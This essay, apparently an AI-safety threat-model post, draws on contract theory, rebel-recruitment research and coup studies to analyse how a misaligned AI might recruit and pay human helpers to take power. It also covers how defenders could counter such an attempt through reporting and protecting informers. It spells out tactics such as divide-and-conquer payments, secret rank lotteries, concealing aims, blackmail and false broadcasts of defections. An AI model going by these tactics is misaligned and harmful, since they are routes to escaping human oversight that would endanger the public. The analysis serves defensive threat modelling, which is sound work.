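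*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) illustrates the theory with two people. Taking part costs each person 1 if the other also takes part, and 2 if the other doesn't. If an organiser pays each of them 1, joint participation is an equilibrium, but they might still both stay out. To be certain of both, the organiser must pay one person 2, so that he takes part whatever the other does, and the other then needs only 1. Economists call this divide and conquer, because securing one person's unconditional support reduces the payment the other needs.

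Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* shows that, for a large class of models, winning people over one after another is the best scheme under a range of pessimistic assumptions about how they will behave, not only when planning for the worst equilibrium. The theory matters less when recruits can replace one another, because an AI that needed only one person's help would have nobody to coordinate.

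### Three recruits who want only the reward

An AI's recruits might have no wish to see it win. Suppose that three people care only about their own rewards, with the same cost of joining and the same chances of success as before. The AI promises each of them a reward if the attempt succeeds, and it has to pay all three because it cannot tell who helped. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), a set of slides, summarises a 2004 paper on this problem.

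A person joins if the reward, multiplied by how much he raises the chance of success, is at least 1.

| Others who are certain to join | Rise in the chance of success | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5 |
| One | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| Two | 0.5 | 2 |

If each recruit trusts the others to join, a reward of 2 each is enough, or 6 in all. But with that reward, nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since someone who joined alone would have a 20% chance of getting 2. To make joining the only equilibrium, the AI must promise 5 to the first supporter, 3.33 to the second and 2 to the third. The total is 10.33, and the first supporter gets 3 of the extra 4.33.

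The rewards are unequal even though the recruits are identical. In one of Winter's examples, the cheapest reliable scheme pays 8, 4 and 2 to three people whose costs differ by no more than 0.002%. The largest reward goes to the person with the lowest cost.

When recruits differ in importance, the organiser can promise less in total by starting with the most important one. Halac gives an example from work with Ilan Kremer and Eyal Winter, in which a firm needs 3 units of capital and two investors have 2 units and 1 unit. Each could earn 10% safely elsewhere, and the project's chance of success is proportional to the capital it attracts. If the firm wins over the large investor first, it can promise 15% to him and 10% to the small one, or 0.4 units in total. If it starts with the small investor, it has to promise him 30%, and the total rises to 0.5 units. A misaligned AI would similarly have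 to promise less if it started with a powerful backer rather than a minor one, unless the powerful backer had more to lose.

The AI's task would be easier if recruits could agree on a joint decision. Winter finds that equal, low rewards are then sufficient, which would bring the total down to 6. If people instead decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions, the total can fall further. In the three-person case, it would be 4.25, with rewards of 1, 1.25 and 2. The first recruit needs the smallest reward because the others would follow his example, so he is choosing between certain success and certain failure. However, if other recruits can see him join, the police may be able to as well.

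A more elaborate contract could remove the extra cost without any of this. In Yuan (2026), *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, team members choose between two public messages, "collaborate" and "monopolize", which determine their bonuses if the project succeeds. Everyone then works at the lowest possible cost, provided that people discard any strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. In the three-person case, that cost would be 6, so 10.33 is the cost when rewards are simple and public. To use Yuan's contract, an AI would have to convince recruits that it would follow the contract's rules after it had won.

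### What secrecy saves

The AI could also lower the price by leaving recruits unsure of their place in the order. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, study a firm that privately offers each worker a bonus to be paid if a project succeeds. A recruit who thinks he is equally likely to come first, second or third expects to raise the chance of success by one third, the average of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. He needs a reward of 3, so the total is 9 instead of 10.33, and identical recruits get the same reward.

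It is harder to see why everyone would be certain to join, since nobody gets the 5 that would make it worthwhile to join alone. Halac and colleagues solve this problem for two workers with a lottery, which also works for three. The organiser draws a starting number at random, then randomly assigns that number and the next two to the three recruits, one each. Each recruit learns only his own number.

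Someone with number 1 knows he is first, gets 5, and joins. Someone with number 2 knows anyone holding number 1 will join, someone with number 3 knows the same about numbers 1 and 2, and so on. A recruit in the middle of the range cannot tell whether he is first, second or third, so he will join for 3. With 100 possible starting numbers, almost everyone is in the middle, and the expected total payment is about 9.02.

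This scheme depends on strong commitments. Recruits must believe that the organiser will pay them after it succeeds, which is a problem for any reward an AI promises to deliver after its victory. They must also believe that it ran the lottery honestly, although each recruit sees only one number. An AI that could cheat would tell each recruit that the other two had already joined and offer them 2, but recruits who expected this would not believe the AI.

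Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone sees them, but not when the offers are private and people who receive a surprising offer keep the same guesses about what others have received. Secrecy therefore saves an organiser money if people trust the organiser to follow a fixed plan, but without that trust it can leave the organiser unable to divide them.

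Recruits could undo the saving by comparing terms. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove to one another what the firm has offered them, the firm cannot count on doing better than it would with public contracts. They suggest this may be why many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay. An AI could try to keep its recruits apart, but its promises would then be harder to believe, as are those of Myerson's absolute leader.

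### Markets in which both sides divide

Much of the evidence and theory about divide-and-conquer offers concerns firms that enter a market or try to keep others out. Economists call it naked exclusion when an established seller pays customers to sign contracts not to buy from a newcomer. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley set out the theory in 1991, and Segal and Whinston improved it in 2000.

Suppose three buyers would each save 10 if a newcomer entered the market. The established seller would earn 7 more from each buyer if it kept the newcomer out. It gains less than the buyers lose because buyers purchase less at the higher price. Paying all three to refuse the newcomer would cost 30 and bring in only 21. But if the newcomer needs at least two customers to cover its costs, the seller has to sign up only two. It pays them 20 in total, earns 21, and leaves the third buyer 10 worse off.

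The seller may not have to pay the 20. A buyer who expects the other two to sign cannot save the newcomer by refusing, so he might as well sign for nothing. The seller can encourage this belief by approaching the buyers one at a time. As with the dictator's bribe, he then avoids paying much because the buyers know he could pay. The first buyer foresees that if he refuses, the seller will find it worthwhile to pay the other two to sign, so he signs for almost nothing, and the next buyer then reasons the same way.

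Exclusion fails in this example if the newcomer can survive with one customer, because the seller would then have to pay all three buyers. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) say in *Naked Exclusion*, a reply to Segal and Whinston, that exclusive contracts normally cost too much to be profitable, and that the exceptions require special conditions, such as a minimum size below which firms cannot operate.

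*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested experimentally whether buyers are protected by talking to one another. Communication made exclusion less likely and the seller's offers more generous when the seller had to make every buyer the same offer. But if the seller could treat buyers differently, communication led it to make divide-and-conquer offers instead. Allowing the seller to discriminate made exclusion more likely when buyers could communicate. Defenders who rely on consultation among governments should therefore also try to stop any of them from accepting special terms.

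Newcomers can divide customers too. In *Chicken and Egg*, Caillaud and Jullien model competition between matchmaking services, which are useful only if both sides of a market join. For example, an app might connect riders with drivers, where each side acts as a single customer. Riders gain 12 and drivers gain 8 from an app if the other side also uses it, and nothing otherwise. The established app charges each side 6.

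A new app that charged the drivers 5 and the riders 5 might attract nobody, since whoever moved first would find it empty. Its owner could instead pay the drivers just over 2, because they would give up only 2 by leaving the old app. The riders would then have no drivers on the old app and would pay up to 12 to follow them, so the owner could keep almost 10.

To prevent this, the established app has to make the drivers expensive to lure away. It could do so by paying them 4 and charging the riders 8. A newcomer would then have to pay the drivers 12, which is all it could collect from the riders. If it lured the riders first, it would spend 4, and the drivers would pay at most 4 to follow, because they could stay and keep the old app's payment. The newcomer can't profit either way, so the established app keeps both groups and earns 4.

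Both firms would subsidise the drivers, but the established app pays 4 and the newcomer would have to pay 12, because it must match the subsidy and also compensate the drivers for the riders they might lose. Caillaud and Jullien find that one firm can take the whole market at a profit when customers pay only to register and use just one service. If drivers could use both apps, they would lose nothing by trying the new one and would accept a token payment. A government might likewise demand much less from an AI for cooperating with it if the government could keep its existing alliances than if it had to break them.

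Looking at a single contest can exaggerate the advantage of being established. In *The value of switching costs*, Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos consider a seller who faces a new entrant in every period. If switching costs every customer the same amount, the seller's total profit over all periods is only what it could earn in one. For example, if switching costs 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the seller can charge only 1 a period, because each entrant would give up 9 now to become the next established seller. In *The Value of Incumbency When Platforms Face Heterogeneous Customers*, Biglaiser and Crémer (2020) similarly find that single-period models generally exaggerate the value of incumbency. A patient AI that expected to keep power would also be willing to pay more for its first supporters, if it had the funds.

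### When nobody enforces the contracts and failure is dangerous

Naked exclusion is weaker in politics, whichever side attempts it, because courts can hold a buyer to an exclusive contract but would not enforce a contract to support or oppose a revolt. A citizen who takes the ruler's 0.5 to stay at home can still join the revolt once he sees two others rebelling. Someone who takes an AI's money in return for support can still do nothing or join the defenders.

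Exclusive contracts could still protect an AI product already in wide use, if a safer replacement needed many customers to pay for its development. The company selling the product would make the contracts, and courts might enforce them. The AI would benefit without having to persuade or bribe anyone.

The lesson from platforms about subsidizing one side of a market first applies only in part to an AI seeking power. A new platform can quickly recover the subsidy from the other side, but an AI would usually have to win before it could recover what it gave its first supporters. Those supporters would also take a greater risk than an app's customers, because they may go to prison if the takeover fails, while customers of a failed app can return to their old one.

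Punishment greatly increases the rewards needed to recruit the first supporters. If everyone who joined loses a further 1 when the attempt fails, the rewards in the three-person case rise to 9, 5 and 2, or 16 in all. If each recruit trusted the others to join, the total would still be 6, because success would be certain. The following table compares this with other ways of rewarding supporters.

| How the AI pays | Total if recruits trust one another to join | Total to make joining certain | Total to make joining certain if failure costs each person who joined 1 |
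|---|---|---|---|
| On success, to all three | 6 | 10.33 | 16 |
| On success, to all three, with each unsure of his place | 6 | 9 | 12.9 |
| On success, only to those who joined | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| In advance, for help it can check | 3 | 3 | 4.3 |

Threatening punishment takes few resources, since the defenders have to carry it out only after a failed attempt, but they must be able to find the people who took part. The threat also has much less effect when the AI pays in advance, because someone who already has his money needs to know whether the attempt will succeed only to judge the risk of punishment. A threat model in which an AI has plenty of money and buys small, checkable services is therefore more plausible than one in which it promises many people a share of its victory.

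An AI might also do some of the work itself. If it could replace one of the three recruits, and the other two knew this, the attempt would start with a 20% chance of success. The AI would then have to promise 5.33 instead of 10.33, or 7 instead of 16 if the defenders punished failure. Replacing a third of the recruits would cut the total promised by about half because the first supporter has to be promised the most.

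## Ask who would accept an offer and who would report it

The prices worked out so far don't account for the risk that recruits take the AI's money without doing the work, or that someone reports the offer. Rebel leaders face both risks, and research on them suggests that money is less useful to a challenger than to a ruler.

### When money attracts the wrong recruits

*Inside Rebellion* (Weinstein 2006) divides potential rebels into investors, who believe in the cause and will accept danger now for rewards that may come years later, and consumers, who want a quick gain. Each person knows which kind he is, but the leader doesn't know who is which.

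Suppose 100 people hear about a new rebel group, and 20 of them are investors. A leader with no money can offer only danger now and a share of victory later. The other 80, the consumers, stay away, so his 20 recruits are all investors. A richer leader pays enough to make up for the danger, and all 100 people want to join. If he has room for 20 and cannot tell investors from consumers, he can expect to get about four investors. He spends more than the poor leader and gets a less committed group. This is called adverse selection, where an offer attracts the people its maker least wants.

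The consumers also cause trouble after they join. They expect regular rewards, and Weinstein argues that leaders have to tolerate looting and indiscipline to keep them. Looting turns villagers against the group, so it has to take by force the food and information villagers might have given freely. Weinstein's 2005 article, *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, calls this a rebel "resource curse", after the damage that natural wealth can do to a state's institutions.

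Outside money helped the ruler in the two-group model because the people he bribed only had to refuse to revolt. A herder who takes the bribe and goes home has done all the ruler wanted, whether or not he feels loyal. A challenger pays people to act, so their motives matter more, and the result that outside money helps the divider is weaker. It still holds for work the challenger can check before paying, since a consumer can do that work as well as an investor. It may fail when helpers must keep a secret for months or turn down a better offer.

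A misaligned AI could not easily copy the poor rebels either. According to Weinstein, people believe a poor leader's promises only where ethnic, religious or ideological ties connect them to him. An AI would have no such ties, though it might pretend to. Thaler argues in *Strategic Pandering and Rebel Recruitment* that rebel leaders can win over people who ought to oppose them by hiding their real aims and claiming to share those people's grievances. Someone who believed an AI was a human ally could be as committed as any investor, but his commitment might end when he learned the truth.

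### How good the evidence is

Weinstein interviewed nearly 200 fighters and civilians and compared four rebel organisations. The National Resistance Army in Uganda recruited through ethnic ties, and the national organisation of Peru's Shining Path recruited through ideology. Renamo, in Mozambique, had a foreign patron, and the Shining Path's committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley drew money from the drug trade. These last two groups abused civilians widely, while the first two used violence more selectively.

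The comparison within Peru is especially useful because the valley committee and the more disciplined national organisation belonged to the same movement. But Weinstein was explaining violence against civilians, not victory. The National Resistance Army took power in 1986, whereas the Shining Path never did, despite its committed members. Renamo fought for 16 years. The four cases support the claim that money changes who joins and how members behave, but they do not show that rich challengers usually lose.

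Larson and Lewis (2014) argue in *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* that most new rebel groups in weak states have hardly any money or weapons and acquire them only after showing that they can fight. They cite a study of 13 civil wars in which natural resources seemed especially likely to matter. None of the armed groups in those wars had paid for its start by selling resources. In Uganda, foreign governments typically waited until a group had kept a base in the country for two to four years before supplying many weapons. An AI that earned or stole a large sum before it approached anyone would therefore have few close precedents.

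Wyer describes one of the closest cases, from Colombia. After the rebel movement FARC made peace with the government in 2016, local commanders used cocaine profits to quickly set up viable splinter groups. Money did not ruin these groups at the start, but the commanders already knew how to run an armed organisation and whom to recruit. An AI with money but no such contacts would have a harder task.

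Many rebels also join for reasons unrelated to pay. *Who Fights?* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2008) compares 1,043 former fighters from Sierra Leone's civil war with 184 people who had not fought. Nearly nine in ten of the former fighters from the main rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front, said it had abducted them. Some may have exaggerated to avoid blame, but it would be hard to explain so many answers that way. *Rebel Motivations and Repression* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, 2022) nonetheless cites this work as evidence that many rebels fought for loot, drug profits and other material gains. Poverty and lack of education also made people more likely to join the militias that fought the rebels, so they cannot explain why someone chose the rebel side.

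Fear of the government can also lead people to help its challengers. Weinstein describes a Ugandan villager, whom he calls Samuel, who began to supply food to the National Resistance Army without needing to be paid. The rebels had threatened to kill his family if anyone reported them. But government soldiers were killing and raping people in his village, and he came to see the rebels as the safer side.

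### How a leader keeps recruits loyal

Gates (2017) finds in *Membership matters* that groups that rely on force to recruit keep their members at least as well as groups of volunteers, although one would expect abducted recruits to escape at the first chance.

*Recruitment, Retention, and Religion in Rebel Groups* (Gates and Nordås, 2014) separates the condition for joining a rebel group from the condition for staying loyal to it. A volunteer joins only if the group offers him more than ordinary life does, and he stays loyal only if loyalty is worth more to him than betrayal. An abducted recruit never chose to join, so the group has to satisfy only the second condition.

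A simplified version of their model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that ordinary life is worth 1 a period and membership is worth b. A member who betrays the group still gets b in that period and also gains g. The group then punishes him with probability P, which leaves him with nothing from then on. If he escapes punishment, he returns to ordinary life. With a discount factor of 0.9, he stays loyal if

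b ≥ g/9 + (1 − P).

Let g be 0.9. If the group punishes eight out of ten traitors, membership has to be worth only 0.3 to keep a captive from leaving. If it punishes one in ten, membership has to be worth 1, as much as a volunteer would have demanded to join.

The benefit b can include friendship, a sense of purpose or the hope of salvation as well as pay. Gates and Nordås build on a model by Gates (2002) in which geography, ethnicity and ideology affect whether a leader can prevent defection. In their version, a leader is less likely to punish traitors who are socially or ideologically distant from the group's centre. Comrades notice when a well-connected member changes his behaviour, but they may hardly know someone on the edge of the group.

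A misaligned AI would be distant from its helpers in most of these ways. It might watch them through their phones and accounts more closely than any commander could, but to punish them it would need other people, machines in the right place or damaging information about them. Blackmail would work at any distance, though a victim could weaken the AI's hold by confessing to the authorities.

Lewis's *How Insurgency Begins* finds that new rebel groups rarely coerce civilians, because they cannot yet monitor people or carry out threats. The Lord's Resistance Army, which later abducted roughly 25,000 Ugandan children, began by trying to win over villagers with songs and friendly conversation. The evidence that coercion works comes mostly from groups that already had armed men in place, so it applies poorly to an AI that is just starting to approach people.

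### Which recruits punishment deters

When a government arrests some rebels, the effect on the others depends on what they hope to gain. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not Bruce, who helped develop selectorate theory) and Shadmehr compare people who want psychological rewards, such as justice or a place in history, with those who want a share of the spoils. Both kinds of reward come only if the rebellion succeeds, but the winners have to divide the spoils, while one person's pride in victory does not reduce another's.

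In the model, a rebellion succeeds if the share of citizens who join exceeds the regime's strength. Each citizen has a slightly inaccurate impression of that strength and decides whether to join. Anyone who joins gives up c. After a victory, each ideological rebel gets 1. Material rebels divide a fixed total, so each gets 1 if everyone joined and 2 if only half did.

Someone who is exactly undecided about rebelling treats every turnout, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. Setting his expected reward equal to his cost, c, gives the strongest regime that each kind of rebel can overthrow. The limit is 1 − c for ideological rebels and e^(−c) for material ones, where e is about 2.718.

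| Cost of joining | Limit for ideological rebels | Limit for material rebels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If a regime falls only when more than half of its citizens revolt, raising the punishment for joining from 0.2 to 0.6 protects it from ideological rebels but not from material ones. Harsher punishment discourages some material rebels but leaves a larger share of the spoils for each of those who remain.

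An AI would benefit from the same effect if it promised its helpers shares of a fixed prize, but not if it promised each helper a set amount, because one helper's arrest would then add nothing to another's reward. With set amounts, punishment would deter paid helpers as strongly as the model predicts it would deter believers.

Believers are more dangerous than paid helpers after a failed attempt. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr show that when people want psychological rewards, the committed core left behind by repression finds it easier to start a new movement. If defenders broke up a network of paid helpers, it might therefore stay broken up, while a network of people who shared the AI's apparent aims could recover.

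Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr's model makes ideological rebels less likely to succeed, which seems to contradict Weinstein. But the model explains how many people join and treats every rebel as equally useful, whereas Weinstein is concerned with how well recruits behave once they have joined. A challenger that needed a crowd would therefore have more reason to worry about turnout, and one that needed a few discreet specialists would worry more about loyalty.

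### Most new rebel groups fail early

Lewis traced every rebel group that formed in Uganda after Yoweri Museveni took power in 1986. She found 16, and only four became a serious threat to the government. The other 12 never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the government destroyed them or drove them across a border.

Most histories of civil war leave out such failures. A widely used dataset, Correlates of War, includes only one of the 16 groups, and a more detailed one compiled by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo includes seven. Lewis also collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Only 32% of them appear in the Uppsala and Oslo dataset, according to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Anyone who estimates a challenger's chances from well-known rebellions will therefore overestimate them. Former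 rebel leaders in Uganda made a similar mistake. Many told Larson and Lewis that they had expected to repeat the success of Museveni, who had started with 26 men.

Lewis attributes most of the early failures to information reaching the government. A new group is small and poorly armed, so even a weak government can destroy it once it knows who the members are and where they hide. People who live nearby often know both. The group can survive without their food or money but not without their silence, since a few informers can be enough to end it.

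Villagers decide whether to inform on rebels partly by listening to relatives they trust. Larson and Lewis argue that favourable rumours about rebels spread easily where marriage links many families over a wide area. People there expect their neighbours to keep quiet and to disapprove of anyone who informs. Where kinship networks are fragmented, the rumours don't reach some families, who then tell the government what they know.

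In rural Uganda, links of this kind were more common in ethnically uniform areas. Larson and Lewis found that the chance of two randomly chosen residents belonging to different ethnic groups averaged 20% where rebel groups became viable and 47% where they failed. With only 16 rebel groups, this comparison cannot rule out other explanations, such as shared political preferences. They also looked more closely at two rebel groups that formed in eastern Uganda in 1987 and found no strong evidence that local grievances were greater where the successful one began.

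### Every approach creates a possible informer

A ruler can offer bribes openly, because the people he bribes have no higher authority to complain to. A challenger takes a risk each time it approaches someone, because anyone who refuses the offer can report it.

Suppose each person an AI approaches has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has reported it after n approaches is then 0.95^n, which is 60% for 10 approaches and 8% for 50. If one person in ten agrees to help, the AI needs about 10 approaches to find one helper and about 50 to find five. Like the credibility problem, the need for secrecy therefore mainly limits plans that require several willing helpers.

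People who agree to help can change their minds later. If each of five helpers has a 5% chance of reporting in any month, the chance that all five stay silent for ten months is again only 8%. This risk is much smaller for a single quick service.

These figures are too pessimistic for a challenger whose contacts tend to make the same choice. Suppose that nobody in nine out of ten communities would ever report an approach, while each person in the tenth has a 50% chance of reporting. The average chance is still 5%, but a rebel who approaches 50 people in one randomly chosen community has a 90% chance of remaining secret. If he approached one person in each of 50 communities, that chance would fall back to 8%.

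An AI that wrote to strangers around the world would be closer to the second case, because its contacts would have no common loyalty to keep them quiet. They might still all stay silent if they believed the same cover story, for example that they were doing ordinary work for a company, because they would see nothing to report.

One report can also affect whether others follow. If it leads to a public warning, people who ignored a strange message may recognise it and come forward. If officials dismiss the first few reports, later witnesses may not bother. Suppose officials take only one report in five seriously, and each decision is independent. Each approach then has a 1% chance of alerting them instead of 5%, and the chance that 50 approaches go unnoticed rises from 8% to about 60%. A defender could gain as much from reading reports properly as from persuading more people to send them.

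A report is also worth less if it does not help defenders find the challenger. In Uganda, a villager could lead soldiers to a rebel camp, but someone who receives an anonymous message from an AI may not know which system sent it or where it is running. If the AI is using its developer's computers, the developer may be able to trace the message in its records and shut the system down. But if the AI has copies elsewhere, the report might prompt a search without ending the AI's attempt to gain power.

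### Informing as a rival offer

Someone who has joined a challenger can weigh continued membership against the defenders' offer of a reward, protection or a lighter sentence for informing. In the simplified model of loyalty, the defenders' reward is part of g, and protecting informers lowers P.

If a volunteer's membership is worth 1 a period, the same as ordinary life, and the group punishes eight traitors out of ten, the defenders have to offer him more than 7.2 to make him inform. If they can protect him completely, any reward is enough, however small. A reward may therefore achieve little unless informers can rely on protection from revenge. A person who had committed a crime for the group might also need immunity from prosecution.

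Weinstein's account of Samuel's village shows how a government can waste this advantage. One villager volunteered to lead government soldiers to a rebel camp. The soldiers shot him on the way and claimed he had planned an ambush. After that, nobody in the village could have felt safe helping the government.

An employee who suspects that his company's AI has made him an improper offer might fear his employer more than the AI. He could lose his job, or colleagues might accuse him of misusing the system. Letting him report the offer confidentially to someone outside the company would reduce those risks without requiring him to prove what the AI intended.

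Rich challengers face a greater danger from informers because of adverse selection. A consumer who joined an AI's plan for money has no personal reason to refuse a better offer from the police. The AI could raise his pay, but it would have to keep outbidding defenders who might need to pay him only once. An investor is harder to bribe, though he may leave without being paid to if he discovers that the AI deceived him.

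Good information can also prevent attempts. Lewis (2012), in *How Rebellion Begins*, argues that domestic intelligence services give the state access to local networks, which deters new groups because potential rebels expect the government to find them. A misaligned AI that expected to be reported might hold back for the same reason. It might instead choose a plan that involved fewer people, so better reporting could change the attempt without preventing it.

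### AI systems that persuade and pay people

AI systems already persuade people effectively in experiments. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on an online quiz. During the quiz, each person chatted either with a human, who could earn a bonus for persuading them, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model released in 2024. Some persuaders argued for the right answer and others for a wrong one. People chose the answer the AI recommended about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders.

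The AI was more persuasive even when it argued for wrong answers, which reduced the participants' earnings. This shows that people will act against their own interests on an AI's advice if they believe the advice is good, but not that they would knowingly betray an employer or a country. The participants risked only a small payment on a quiz answer and had no reason to report the persuader.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports on much larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Changing a stated opinion after a short conversation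 is still far from deciding to commit a crime.

These results bear most directly on Thaler's argument about leaders who hide their aims. A persuasive AI might convince people that it shared their cause, and it could do so without money. But it would also have to keep up the deception while they acted on it, which the experiments do not test. Newer models may also be more persuasive than those tested, so the results do not show the most an AI could achieve.

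The evidence that AI systems can hire people concerns ordinary work. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), an instance of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It could pay staff of Andon Labs an hourly fee to restock the shelves. Hiring them was easy, but they had helped to design the experiment and had no reason to refuse or report the offer.

A closer test would ask people to break a rule that mattered to them, offer them something in return and give them an easy way to report the request. Researchers could then count how many people accepted, refused silently or reported it, and check whether a larger payment changed the kind of person who accepted. They could also check whether people who worked together made the same choice, since an estimate of how long an AI would stay hidden could be badly wrong if it treated their decisions as independent.

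## Compare the answer with coups and with conquests by outsiders

Few people have had to decide whether to help an AI take power, but many have had to decide whether to help a human challenger. Officers have overthrown the governments they served, and small foreign armies have conquered empires with the help of local allies. Both kinds of challenger had to divide their potential opponents before they had a state's revenue to spend on doing so.

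### How Mobutu and Trujillo took power

The two dictators whom Acemoglu and colleagues use to illustrate the ruler model began as challengers inside an army. The United States occupied the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924 and trained a police force there that became the national army. Trujillo took command of it in 1928. Two years later, rebels led by the politician Rafael Estrella Ureña marched on the capital. Trujillo assured the president of his loyalty, but he had made a deal with the rebels and kept his soldiers in their barracks. Estrella Ureña became provisional president. Within months Trujillo, who still controlled the army, won the presidency in a fraudulent election.

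The default outcome favoured Trujillo. The government would fall if the army did nothing, so he only had to keep his officers from acting.

Mobutu became chief of staff of the Congolese army in July 1960, days after independence. Its soldiers had just mutinied, and rival politicians were gathering their own armed men. He first pushed the politicians aside that September and took over permanently in 1965, during a deadlock between the president and parliament.

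Once in office, both men tried to stop other officers from copying them. Mobutu kept his army weak and called on Belgian and French forces when he needed effective troops. Trujillo often changed the commanders of the army and police.

Mobutu and Trujillo both started with soldiers who obeyed them. A misaligned AI working inside a ministry or a company might have an insider's access, but its colleagues would have no duty to follow its orders. How much it could learn from the two men therefore depends on which parts of a coup require authority.

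### Why officers join the side they expect to win

A coup leader seldom controls the whole army, so the outcome depends on what other officers do. *Seizing Power* (Singh 2014) treats their choice as a coordination problem. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect their soldiers and end up on the winning side.

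Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain by convincing the armed forces that almost everyone in the military supports them and that any resistance is minor, as Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. One way to do this is to seize the main radio station and broadcast these claims. If enough officers believe the claims, they go along with the coup and so make the claims true.

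Governments can use the same method. When senior Soviet officials tried to take power in 1991, they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament building.

A small change to the two-group model shows why expectations can replace bribes. A group that refused the AI's offer in that model risked nothing by refusing, whereas an officer who refuses to join a coup may go to prison if it succeeds. Suppose that choosing the losing side costs him 1/2, whichever side loses, and that his choice is too small to affect the outcome. If the plotters win, he will live under them whatever he does, so his dislike of their rule no longer raises his price. With p for the coup's chance of success, he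 joins if they pay him at least

(1 − p)/2 − p/2 = 1/2 − p.

He wants 0.2 if he thinks the coup has a 30% chance of succeeding, and nothing if he thinks it has a 50% chance. Above 50%, the government would have to pay him to stay loyal. The plotters also rely less on promises about the future, because he is trying to avoid a punishment that could come within days.

### What the counts of coups can show

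About half of all recorded coup attempts succeed. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compare their own count with several others, including Singh's and one by Powell and Thyne, who still update it. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has a broader list that runs to early 2026. It also includes 281 conspiracies, which the table below leaves out.

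| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 (51%) |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 (49%) |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 (48%) |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 (54%) |

Success rates differed widely from the average depending on the plotters' rank. Singh found that coups led by senior generals were the most likely to succeed. Officers and soldiers from the middle and lower ranks led 197 of the 471 attempts. In Albrecht and colleagues' data, elite officers succeeded 76.4% of the time and other officers 29%. Singh argues that senior officers do better because they have the connections and influence to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded.

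Sutton (2016), reviewing *Seizing Power*, objects that rank may simply measure how many troops and weapons an officer controls. Albrecht and colleagues partly answer this, because they classify plotters by membership in the political elite instead of by rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was only a colonel when he moved against General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, but they count him as an elite officer because he sat on the ruling military council. At least 49 of the coups they attribute to outsiders had a general among the plotters. Being inside the ruling circle therefore seems to matter separately from rank, although its members often also control the troops nearest the palace.

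We can learn little from these figures about a challenger with no place in the state. Powell and Thyne define a coup as an attempt by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus", so an attempt by complete outsiders would not appear in their data. An AI that a general trusted might be able to use the general's position, but one that just sorted the general's mail would be worse placed than junior officers, whose attempts fail most of the time.

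The success rate also depends on when plotters choose to act. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, models a group that waits for the first moment when its prospects justify "the risk of hanging". In the simplest case, plotters move once their chance of success reaches

loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure).

If death is as bad for plotters as power is good, they wait for an even chance of success. The success rate then reflects how they weigh risk and reward more than how strong governments are. An AI might weigh these differently. If failure were only a quarter as bad for it as success would be good, perhaps because copies of it would survive, it would act at a 20% chance. It would fail more often than human plotters do, but it would also try in situations where they would wait.

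### Protests, broadcasts and rival forces

Officers who all want the same coup may still hold back if none of them knows what the others think. Suppose two generals would each gain 1 from a joint coup, and a general who moved alone would lose 2. Each should move only if he thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to move. Now suppose the ruler has become unpopular, and each general has an independent 60% chance of hearing this from a private informant. A general who hears it thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other has heard it too, so he does not move. If they instead watch a huge demonstration together, each knows what the other has seen, and a coup becomes possible.

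Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, develop a fuller model of this link. Protests reveal what citizens think, and because they are public, they also help the elite to act together. Members of the elite therefore react more strongly than the information alone would justify. The model predicts a larger effect where the press is free to report protests, and Casper and Tyson find that protests do affect coups more in countries with free media.

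A challenger could exploit this by creating a public sign of weakness, such as a false report that several commanders had already changed sides. It needs no authority to make a convincing fake, so this part of coup theory carries over to an AI. But the history of human plots suggests that a broadcast is seldom enough. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. The claim influenced many officers while Hitler's fate was uncertain, but even supporters began to desert after the radio announced that he was alive. In Tokyo in 1936, rebels occupied much of the city centre and had sympathisers among the senior generals, but their revolt failed after the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

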